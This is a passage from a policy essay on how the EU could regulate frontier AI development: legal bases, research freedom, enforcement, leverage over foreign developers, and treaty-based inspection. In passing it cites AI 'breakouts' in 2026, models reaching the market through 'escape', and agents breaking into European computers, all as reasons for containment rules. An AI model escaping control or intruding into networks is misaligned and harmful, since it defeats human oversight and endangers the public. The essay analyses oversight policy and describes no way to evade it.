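A law on AI research could fail for the same reason if its only purpose were to prevent a catastrophe and it covered a laboratory that never sold anything. A court might find that regulating such a laboratory, like banning advertising on ashtrays, does not serve the market. The judgment does not rule out a safety purpose, however, because the Court accepted that protecting health can be a decisive reason for a law that also serves the market.

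Two later precedents help. In *British American Tobacco* (C-491/01, 2002), the Court upheld limits on tar and nicotine even for cigarettes made in the EU solely for export, because smugglers might have brought them back and undermined the limits on cigarettes sold in the EU. One could argue similarly that an internal model may reach the market through distillation, theft or escape. Directive 2010/63/EU, on animals used in science, also relies on Article 114, and it requires permission for research projects themselves, normally decided within 40 working days. It covers basic research as well as product testing. The justification in its preamble is that differences between national laws could hinder trade in products developed through animal experiments.

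The animal directive is the better precedent, but it replaced national laws that already differed. For AI, the Commission would need evidence that member states were likely to regulate laboratories in conflicting ways. It could also argue that companies developing models under lax national rules gain an unfair advantage. Both arguments are fairly strong for companies that sell frontier models and much weaker for a laboratory that sells nothing. The rules would therefore be easier to defend in court, and to enforce, if they covered every model of any company that offers a systemic-risk model in the EU, rather than all research.

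The other legal bases have their own problems.

- **The environment.** The directive on genetically modified micro-organisms relies on the EU's environmental powers, whereas the directive on releasing such organisms relies on Article 114. Environmental policy includes protecting human health, so it might support rules against an AI that could cause a pandemic. It would be a poor basis for rules against an AI that could take over computer networks.
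- **The flexibility clause.** Article 352 allows measures for which the treaties give no other power, but every government must agree and Parliament must consent. A single country that wanted to protect its own AI company could block the law.
- **Criminal law.** Prison sentences for managers would need a directive under Article 83, which each country would then have to put into its own law.

### Research freedom and national security

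Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. Under Article 52, a restriction on either right must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary for an aim of general interest. The European Commission acknowledges that the AI Act already restricts both rights, and considers the restrictions proportionate. The Charter itself limits freedom of research by forbidding the reproductive cloning of human beings.

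Rules are safest from legal challenge if they restrict how researchers contain a model but leave them free to choose what they study. A requirement for sealed environments or human approval would probably survive such a challenge. MIRI's draft treaty bans research into more efficient training, and that ban would be much harder to defend because it restricts what researchers may study.

Proportionality also requires that no milder measure would work equally well. The Court usually gives legislators a wide margin on technical questions and lets them act before scientists have established how serious a risk is, but they cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk. The breakouts of 2026 make it much easier to justify duties and licences. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be harder to defend because it would rest on forecasts and have no end date. The Omnibus justifies its new ban as "closely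 tailored" and limited to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A suspension of training should similarly apply to a named model, expire unless the AI Office renews it, and be open to challenge in court.

None of these routes would cover a defence ministry that trained its own model. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. A company that sells the same model to an army and to the public would still be covered for its civilian business. The exclusion leaves a serious gap, because military use is one of the settings where losing control could do the most damage. Only the member states could close it, by agreement or through their own laws.

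### Who wants new rules

On 16 September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen borrowed Amodei's phrase to call on Europe to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026) report in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* that she also said Europe need not develop frontier technology itself to gain the most from it. They call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission treated European AI as essential to the continent's independence. This shift might make strict rules easier to accept, since a region that does not expect to lead in frontier AI has less to lose from them.

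Her promises were modest, though. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a meeting with the main laboratories on how Europe can support the industry's own efforts, and further work with partners on evaluation, verification and early warning, but no new law on frontier models. When journalists asked about Amodei's proposals that week, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, according to Soares.

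European developers were more hostile. In a Reuters report of 18 September, the French company Mistral accused some established companies of "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors" (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026, *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*). Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Later that month Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American safety debate was a cover for his rivals' negligence and that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). In October he warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers" if it gave up on frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*).

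Mensch's complaint about negligence is a reasonable argument for binding rules, provided that they apply to the negligent companies. Kristian Kersting, a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a sharper objection to Amodei's plan. He called it "regulatory capture" for a few large companies to define danger, choose their own inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. A public regulator with its own inspectors would address most of his objection.

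Inspecting AI companies may be easier to agree on than slowing development. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted AI development to accelerate but supported independent evaluators inside the companies. Hungary, the clearest example of a government that wants rules beyond the AI Act, also proposes putting experts in AI laboratories.

Two larger countries are sceptical of a slowdown. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, told Loeve and colleagues that he could see how the leading companies would benefit from making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry considered it unrealistic to stop development when Europe needs digital sovereignty. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the most capable models and suggested "mandatory self-regulation" instead, which probably led to the Act's codes of practice. In the Council, four countries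 with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. These three have about 47%, so they would need only one more country.

Parliament is less predictable. Support for the Omnibus fell from 89% of the votes in March to 65% in June. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) attributes the drop partly to the Patriots for Europe group, which refused to back the compromise, and to French liberals and Socialists, most of whom abstained. Members gave von der Leyen's speech a mixed reception, according to Euronews, and sceptics pointed out that most leading developers are outside Europe.

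### Enforcement first

Benifei thinks Europe should deter irresponsible companies instead of banning research. He favours clearer rules, enforcement, fines large enough to hurt companies, and more resources for the AI Office.

There are good reasons to enforce the AI Act before adding new rules. The AI Office can open an investigation now, while even a fast amendment would take most of a year. Real cases would also show legislators which powers fail in practice. And companies would have little reason to fear a new law if the EU had not enforced the existing one.

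The Omnibus gives Benifei some support by requiring the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", although this depends on the annual budget. In its original proposal, the Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom would come from other posts. But those tasks mostly concern AI systems, so the 38 new staff would not necessarily evaluate frontier models.

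More staff would not close the gaps in the Act's scope, which leaves out, for example, a model used only in California. The Commission's claim that it has everything in place depends on its broad reading of when duties begin. Enforcement would eventually lead a court to rule on that reading, but probably only after years of litigation.

The Commission could investigate GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Act clearly covers, while it drafts a short amendment on scope. If the Court later accepted the Commission's broad reading of the Act, the amendment would have taken some legislative time but made the rule clear sooner. If the Court rejected that reading and the Commission had waited to propose an amendment, the Commission would have to start a procedure of at least eight months, without authority over models still in testing.

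## Developers outside the EU

Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so new EU rules would mainly concern companies whose researchers, computers and model weights are abroad. The Commission can fine such a company or close the European market to it, but it cannot send inspectors into a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou without permission, because international law forbids states from enforcing their laws on another state's territory. Without a treaty, the EU has to rely on conditions for selling in Europe, duties on the parts of a company already there, and control over supplies that foreign developers need.

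### Conditions on selling in Europe

The EU often makes access to its market depend on how a company made a product. European medicines inspectors visit factories in India and China, for example. A factory can turn them away, but it may then lose the right to supply European patients. EU and US regulators also accept each other's inspections of most medicine factories. The AI Office could rely on an American AI regulator in the same way if Congress created one with similar standards.

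The Court of Justice has accepted EU rules that cover conduct outside Europe. In 2011 it upheld a rule that charged airlines for the emissions of whole flights to or from EU airports, including the parts over the Atlantic or the United States (C-366/10). American airlines objected that the EU was regulating foreign airspace, but the Court reasoned that the rule applied only to airlines that chose to use European airports. A company that chooses to sell AI models in Europe is in much the same position.

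The EU suspended the airline charge for flights to and from countries outside Europe in November 2012, after China forbade its airlines to take part and the US Congress prepared a law to let the American government forbid its airlines too. A similar condition for AI would probably survive in court, but foreign governments could pressure the EU into dropping it.

### When the strongest model stays in California

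Suppose a US company sells one model in Europe and uses a stronger one only in California, to automate its research. If its duties covered all its systemic-risk models, as proposed earlier, access to the European market might work like this:

1. The company lists every model above the threshold, including those it will never sell, and describes what each one does.
2. It submits a safety case for its internal use of the strongest model.
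3. It lets the AI Office, or an evaluator that both accept, check the safety case on site.
4. The Office approves sales in Europe for a year, on condition that the company reports any large increase in the internal model's permissions.
5. If the company refuses access or breaks the conditions, the Office warns it and then suspends sales of its other models.

The condition is easiest to defend when the internal model helped build the product, for instance by writing its training code or generating its data. The condition then concerns how the company made the product, as rules for medicines do. If the two models are unrelated, a court might consider the suspension disproportionate. The company could also move its research model to a sister company, so the rule would have to cover all companies under the same control.

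The US government might cite national security and forbid the company to admit foreign inspectors. The company would then have to break American law or leave Europe, and it would almost certainly leave. Using an evaluator approved by both the US and the EU is probably the only way to avoid this.

Even without such an order, the company would compare the cost of the condition with the value of the European market. If the rules delay its work by $m$ months a year, each month is worth $V$, and its annual profit from Europe is $\Pi$, it has a financial reason to stay only if

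$$mV < \Pi$$

The company in the earlier example has a turnover of €30 billion and puts the cost of each month of delay at €300 million. If a fifth of its turnover comes from the EU and half of that is profit, it earns €3 billion a year there and should tolerate up to ten months of delay. A 45-day wait would cost it only about €450 million. But if the company thought reaching superintelligence first was worth €2 billion a month, the same wait would cost as much as its entire annual profit from the EU.

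The EU has less leverage over Chinese developers through market access. Several publish their model weights, which anyone in Europe can download, and a company that earns little in the EU would lose little if it were barred from selling there.

### Subsidiaries, data centres and chipmaking machines

A foreign provider must already appoint an authorised representative in the EU before marketing a general-purpose model there, with an exception for less capable open-source models. The representative keeps documents ready for the AI Office but has no control over a training run. A subsidiary has more to lose because it has staff, contracts and money in Europe. EU competition law sometimes lets victims of a cartel sue a subsidiary for its parent's conduct, and an AI law could similarly let regulators collect the parent's fines from its European offices. The law could also require the subsidiary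 to obtain logs from the parent, with daily penalties until the subsidiary complied, though the parent might prefer to pay.

Data centres in Europe are easier to supervise because inspectors can visit them. A law could forbid their operators from running a covered training job, or a large group of research agents, for a developer that lacks authorisation. This would have little effect on developers that train in the United States. Its main benefit would be to keep developers from moving work to Europe when other countries restrict it.

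Europe's most powerful lever over developers outside the EU is its control of chipmaking equipment, but this is also the hardest lever to direct at particular developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced AI chips. The Dutch government licenses its exports and has never let it sell those machines to China. But ASML sells to chip factories, not AI companies, so withholding machines from a factory would reduce the supply of chips to every developer that buys from it, including European ones. The factory would also keep producing chips with the machines it already had. ASML depends on American components and could hardly carry out an export policy that the US government opposed. The EU could more plausibly use this lever together with the United States, for instance by requiring chip factories to record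 who buys their chips.

American controls on chips show how much work such a policy takes. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026), the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200. In November the US Commerce Department also restricted access to chips that Chinese companies had been able to rent in overseas data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, although he thought it was "probably many years behind". Controls can therefore delay a country's developers while giving it a reason to make its own chips.

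### The Brussels effect

The EU would need these levers less if companies and governments outside the EU adopted its rules voluntarily. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies apply EU standards to what they sell elsewhere, and de jure when other governments pass similar laws. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that both forms were likely for parts of the AI Act, which was then still a proposal.

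They give five conditions that favour the de facto form:

- the EU market is large, and multinational companies serve much of it;
- EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere;
- the EU has the expertise to write and enforce good rules;
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes a product somewhat worse or more expensive;
- separate versions for Europe and the rest of the world are costly.

Rules on training meet the last condition unusually well. A company can show a warning label only to Europeans, but it cannot train one model both with and without sealed environments. It would have to train a second model, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. A European rule on how companies train the models they sell could therefore protect people everywhere. But a company can ignore the rule without consequence for a model it uses only in California, because that model has no European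 version to match. The rule would affect internal models only if companies had to apply it to them before selling anything in Europe. It also looks doubtful that the EU meets the condition about expertise, given that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began.

The forecast has had mixed results. Its most confident predictions were about some of the high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. Nobody can test those predictions yet, because the 2026 Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 at the earliest. Siegmann and Anderljung also thought a de facto effect was possible for foundation models, the broad class that includes today's frontier models, although the proposal did not regulate them. Most leading US developers have since signed at least part of the Code of Practice, and their safety policies are not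 limited to Europe. But several had published such policies before the Code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the EU changed them.

South Korea has had a broad AI law since January 2026, with special duties for "high-impact" uses that resemble the EU's high-risk category. Siegmann and Anderljung expected China to borrow more from the EU than the United States would, and thought the US unlikely to pass stricter rules than Europe. Their prediction about the US has held for federal law so far, but California and New York have gone further than the EU on internal deployment, so the EU would be following them if it adopted similar rules. Siegmann and Anderljung partly allowed for this, since they also considered a "California effect" on US federal law.

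### The risk of losing access

Companies have kept AI products out of Europe before. In 2024 Apple delayed AI features for European iPhones until the following year, and Meta withheld a model that could process images. Both blamed European regulation, although their concerns were mainly about competition and data protection law. Stricter rules on development would give companies a stronger reason to stay out of the European market.

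*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts drafted between May and September, treats guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial for Europe. It focuses on securing access to foreign models rather than building European ones, because a successful European frontier project would be extremely expensive. Uuk reports that one of its authors presented it to the AI Board in November.

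Because Europe depends on outside developers, excluding one from the EU market would also harm Europe. If European hospitals and software companies rely on a few American models, losing one could disrupt their work immediately, while its developer would lose only part of its revenue. The threat of exclusion is credible against one company that refuses rules its competitors accept, because customers can switch, but much less credible against all the leading companies at once. The EU could make it somewhat more credible by blocking only new releases and letting existing customers keep the models they already use.

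Oversight would also weaken if a company left the EU market. A rule based on market access would not bind a developer with no European business, yet its agents could still break into European computers. Conditions that nearly all developers can meet, such as inspection and a limit on agents' permissions, would therefore probably do more for safety than stricter conditions that drive companies out.

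The US government can apply pressure too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. In November 2026 the US wanted to turn Pax Silica, its alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact. EU countries raised concerns about vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

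The EU would have more bargaining power if other countries imposed the same conditions. In the earlier example, if the share of turnover at stake rose from a fifth to a third, the delay the company should tolerate would rise from ten months to nearly 17.

### Proposals for an international body

Many governments already support some form of international oversight. On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and Commission President von der Leyen issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland. The signatories, headed by Norway's prime minister and Finland's president, include the leaders of Germany, Spain and the Netherlands. They want companies to submit to mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members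 to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

So many leaders have never come closer to proposing an international AI inspectorate, but agreeing to "explore" one does not commit them to creating it. As with the AI Act, it is also unclear whether testing before "deployment" includes testing before internal use. About 30 countries had signed by early November, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) found that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not on the list on 22 September. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

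Canada wants a Technology Stability Board. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an AI safety organisation with his foreign counterparts in September, according to The Canadian Press (2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he said something had to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The November open letter to the European Council asks the EU to support the board.

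The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial regulators and which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. The board sets standards and reviews how its members apply them, but its decisions are not legally binding. An AI version could start work without a treaty and might spread good practice in testing and incident reporting, though it could not make a government stop a training run.

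At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, companies and governments also jointly pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). But the pledge carries no penalty for failing to share those warnings.

The EU renewed its push for a global pact after the US midterm elections in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. According to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, Brussels hopes that a weaker Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement easier. Von der Leyen sees an opportunity in working with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing the pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

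A friendlier Congress would help with American legislation more than with a treaty. Only the president can ratify a treaty, and only after two-thirds of the senators voting approve it. Democrats could pass a domestic law with fewer votes, but Trump could veto it.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump told President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November that regulation slows innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent argued that regulation could cost the United States its technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. At the UN in September, the United States rejected any push to regulate AI, while 20 countries called for stronger oversight (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

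China publicly favours international rules more than the United States does. In Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, as he had at the White House in September, when Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, 2026, *‘Under human control’*). In 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. China risks little by making these statements while the United States refuses to negotiate, and they do not show that Beijing would admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories.

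The two countries have nevertheless agreed on one narrow limit. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that neither side would let AI launch a major operation by itself. He insisted that their competition would not affect this. The agreement suggests that rivals can accept the same restriction, but Bessent did not explain how either country would check the other's compliance. Trump and Xi could discuss AI again in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

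### What a treaty would add

A treaty could assure an American company that its Chinese competitors will slow down too, by placing the same limits on both, which European law cannot do. If one side pauses alone, it delays frontier AI by at most the length of its lead, but if every country with a frontier developer paused, the delay could last as long as the pause. A treaty could also cover military projects, which EU law leaves to the member states.

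Governments could also agree in advance to admit one another's inspectors, so a company could not use its own government's secrecy rules to refuse them. MIRI's draft treaty relies on such inspections to enforce its limits. Tamper-resistant chips might eventually reduce the number of inspections needed.

The best-known model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its inspectors check these declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. The Gulf War of 1991 revealed that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme while under inspection. The agency then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more access to undeclared places in countries that accept it.

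| | Nuclear inspection | AI inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium; 8 kg of plutonium is the agency's benchmark for one bomb | Chips and the computation they perform |
| Whether someone can copy it | No | Chips no, but model weights easily |
| How quickly inspectors must notice a breach | About a month for material almost ready for use in a weapon | Days, for a large training run |
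| How the leading powers are treated | Five keep their weapons and accept only voluntary inspection | They would need the strictest inspection |

It would take 10,000 H100 chips 56 hours to reach MIRI's proposed limit. An inspector who visited once a month at random would have about an 8% chance of arriving during that time, and would otherwise depend on records. AI inspection would therefore need continuous monitoring of large data centres.

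A bigger obstacle, shown in the last row of the table, is that an AI treaty would have to restrain the two leading countries, whereas nuclear inspection mostly restrains countries without nuclear weapons. The two leaders have less to gain from a treaty than everyone else unless they fear that one of them will lose control of its models.

Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. Under a missile treaty signed in 1987, American inspectors monitored a Soviet, later Russian, factory for 13 years, while their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. They mainly watched what came out of the gates. Inspectors of AI laboratories would have to see much more, because a model can be sent out over a network.

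### States that cheat or stay out

Inspectors can detect a treaty breach without being able to stop it. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea's nuclear declaration did not match its inspectors' measurements. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency can refer such cases to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China, the leading powers in AI, can each veto the Council's decisions. Under an AI treaty with the same procedure, either country could block penalties against itself.

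The penalties would therefore have to work without the Council. For example, the treaty could release the other parties from their limits if a country refused inspectors for 30 days. This would give each country a reason to comply, provided it feared an unrestricted race more than it hoped to win one. But applying the penalty would restart that race just when trust had collapsed.

A treaty does not bind countries that never join. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three acquired nuclear weapons. An AI company could move its research to a country that refused to sign an AI treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, discouraged holdouts by restricting trade with them in the chemicals it covered. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips and chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out.

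This would work well against a small country with no chip industry, and it would slow even China for some years. It would hardly work against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and supply essential parts for the machines. More efficient training methods would also gradually reduce the number of chips a holdout needed. The EU could still begin with a smaller agreement among the countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, to impose the same conditions on selling AI and share inspectors. That would give governments more reason to accept inspection, but it would not restrain one that was willing to accept the consequences of refusing.
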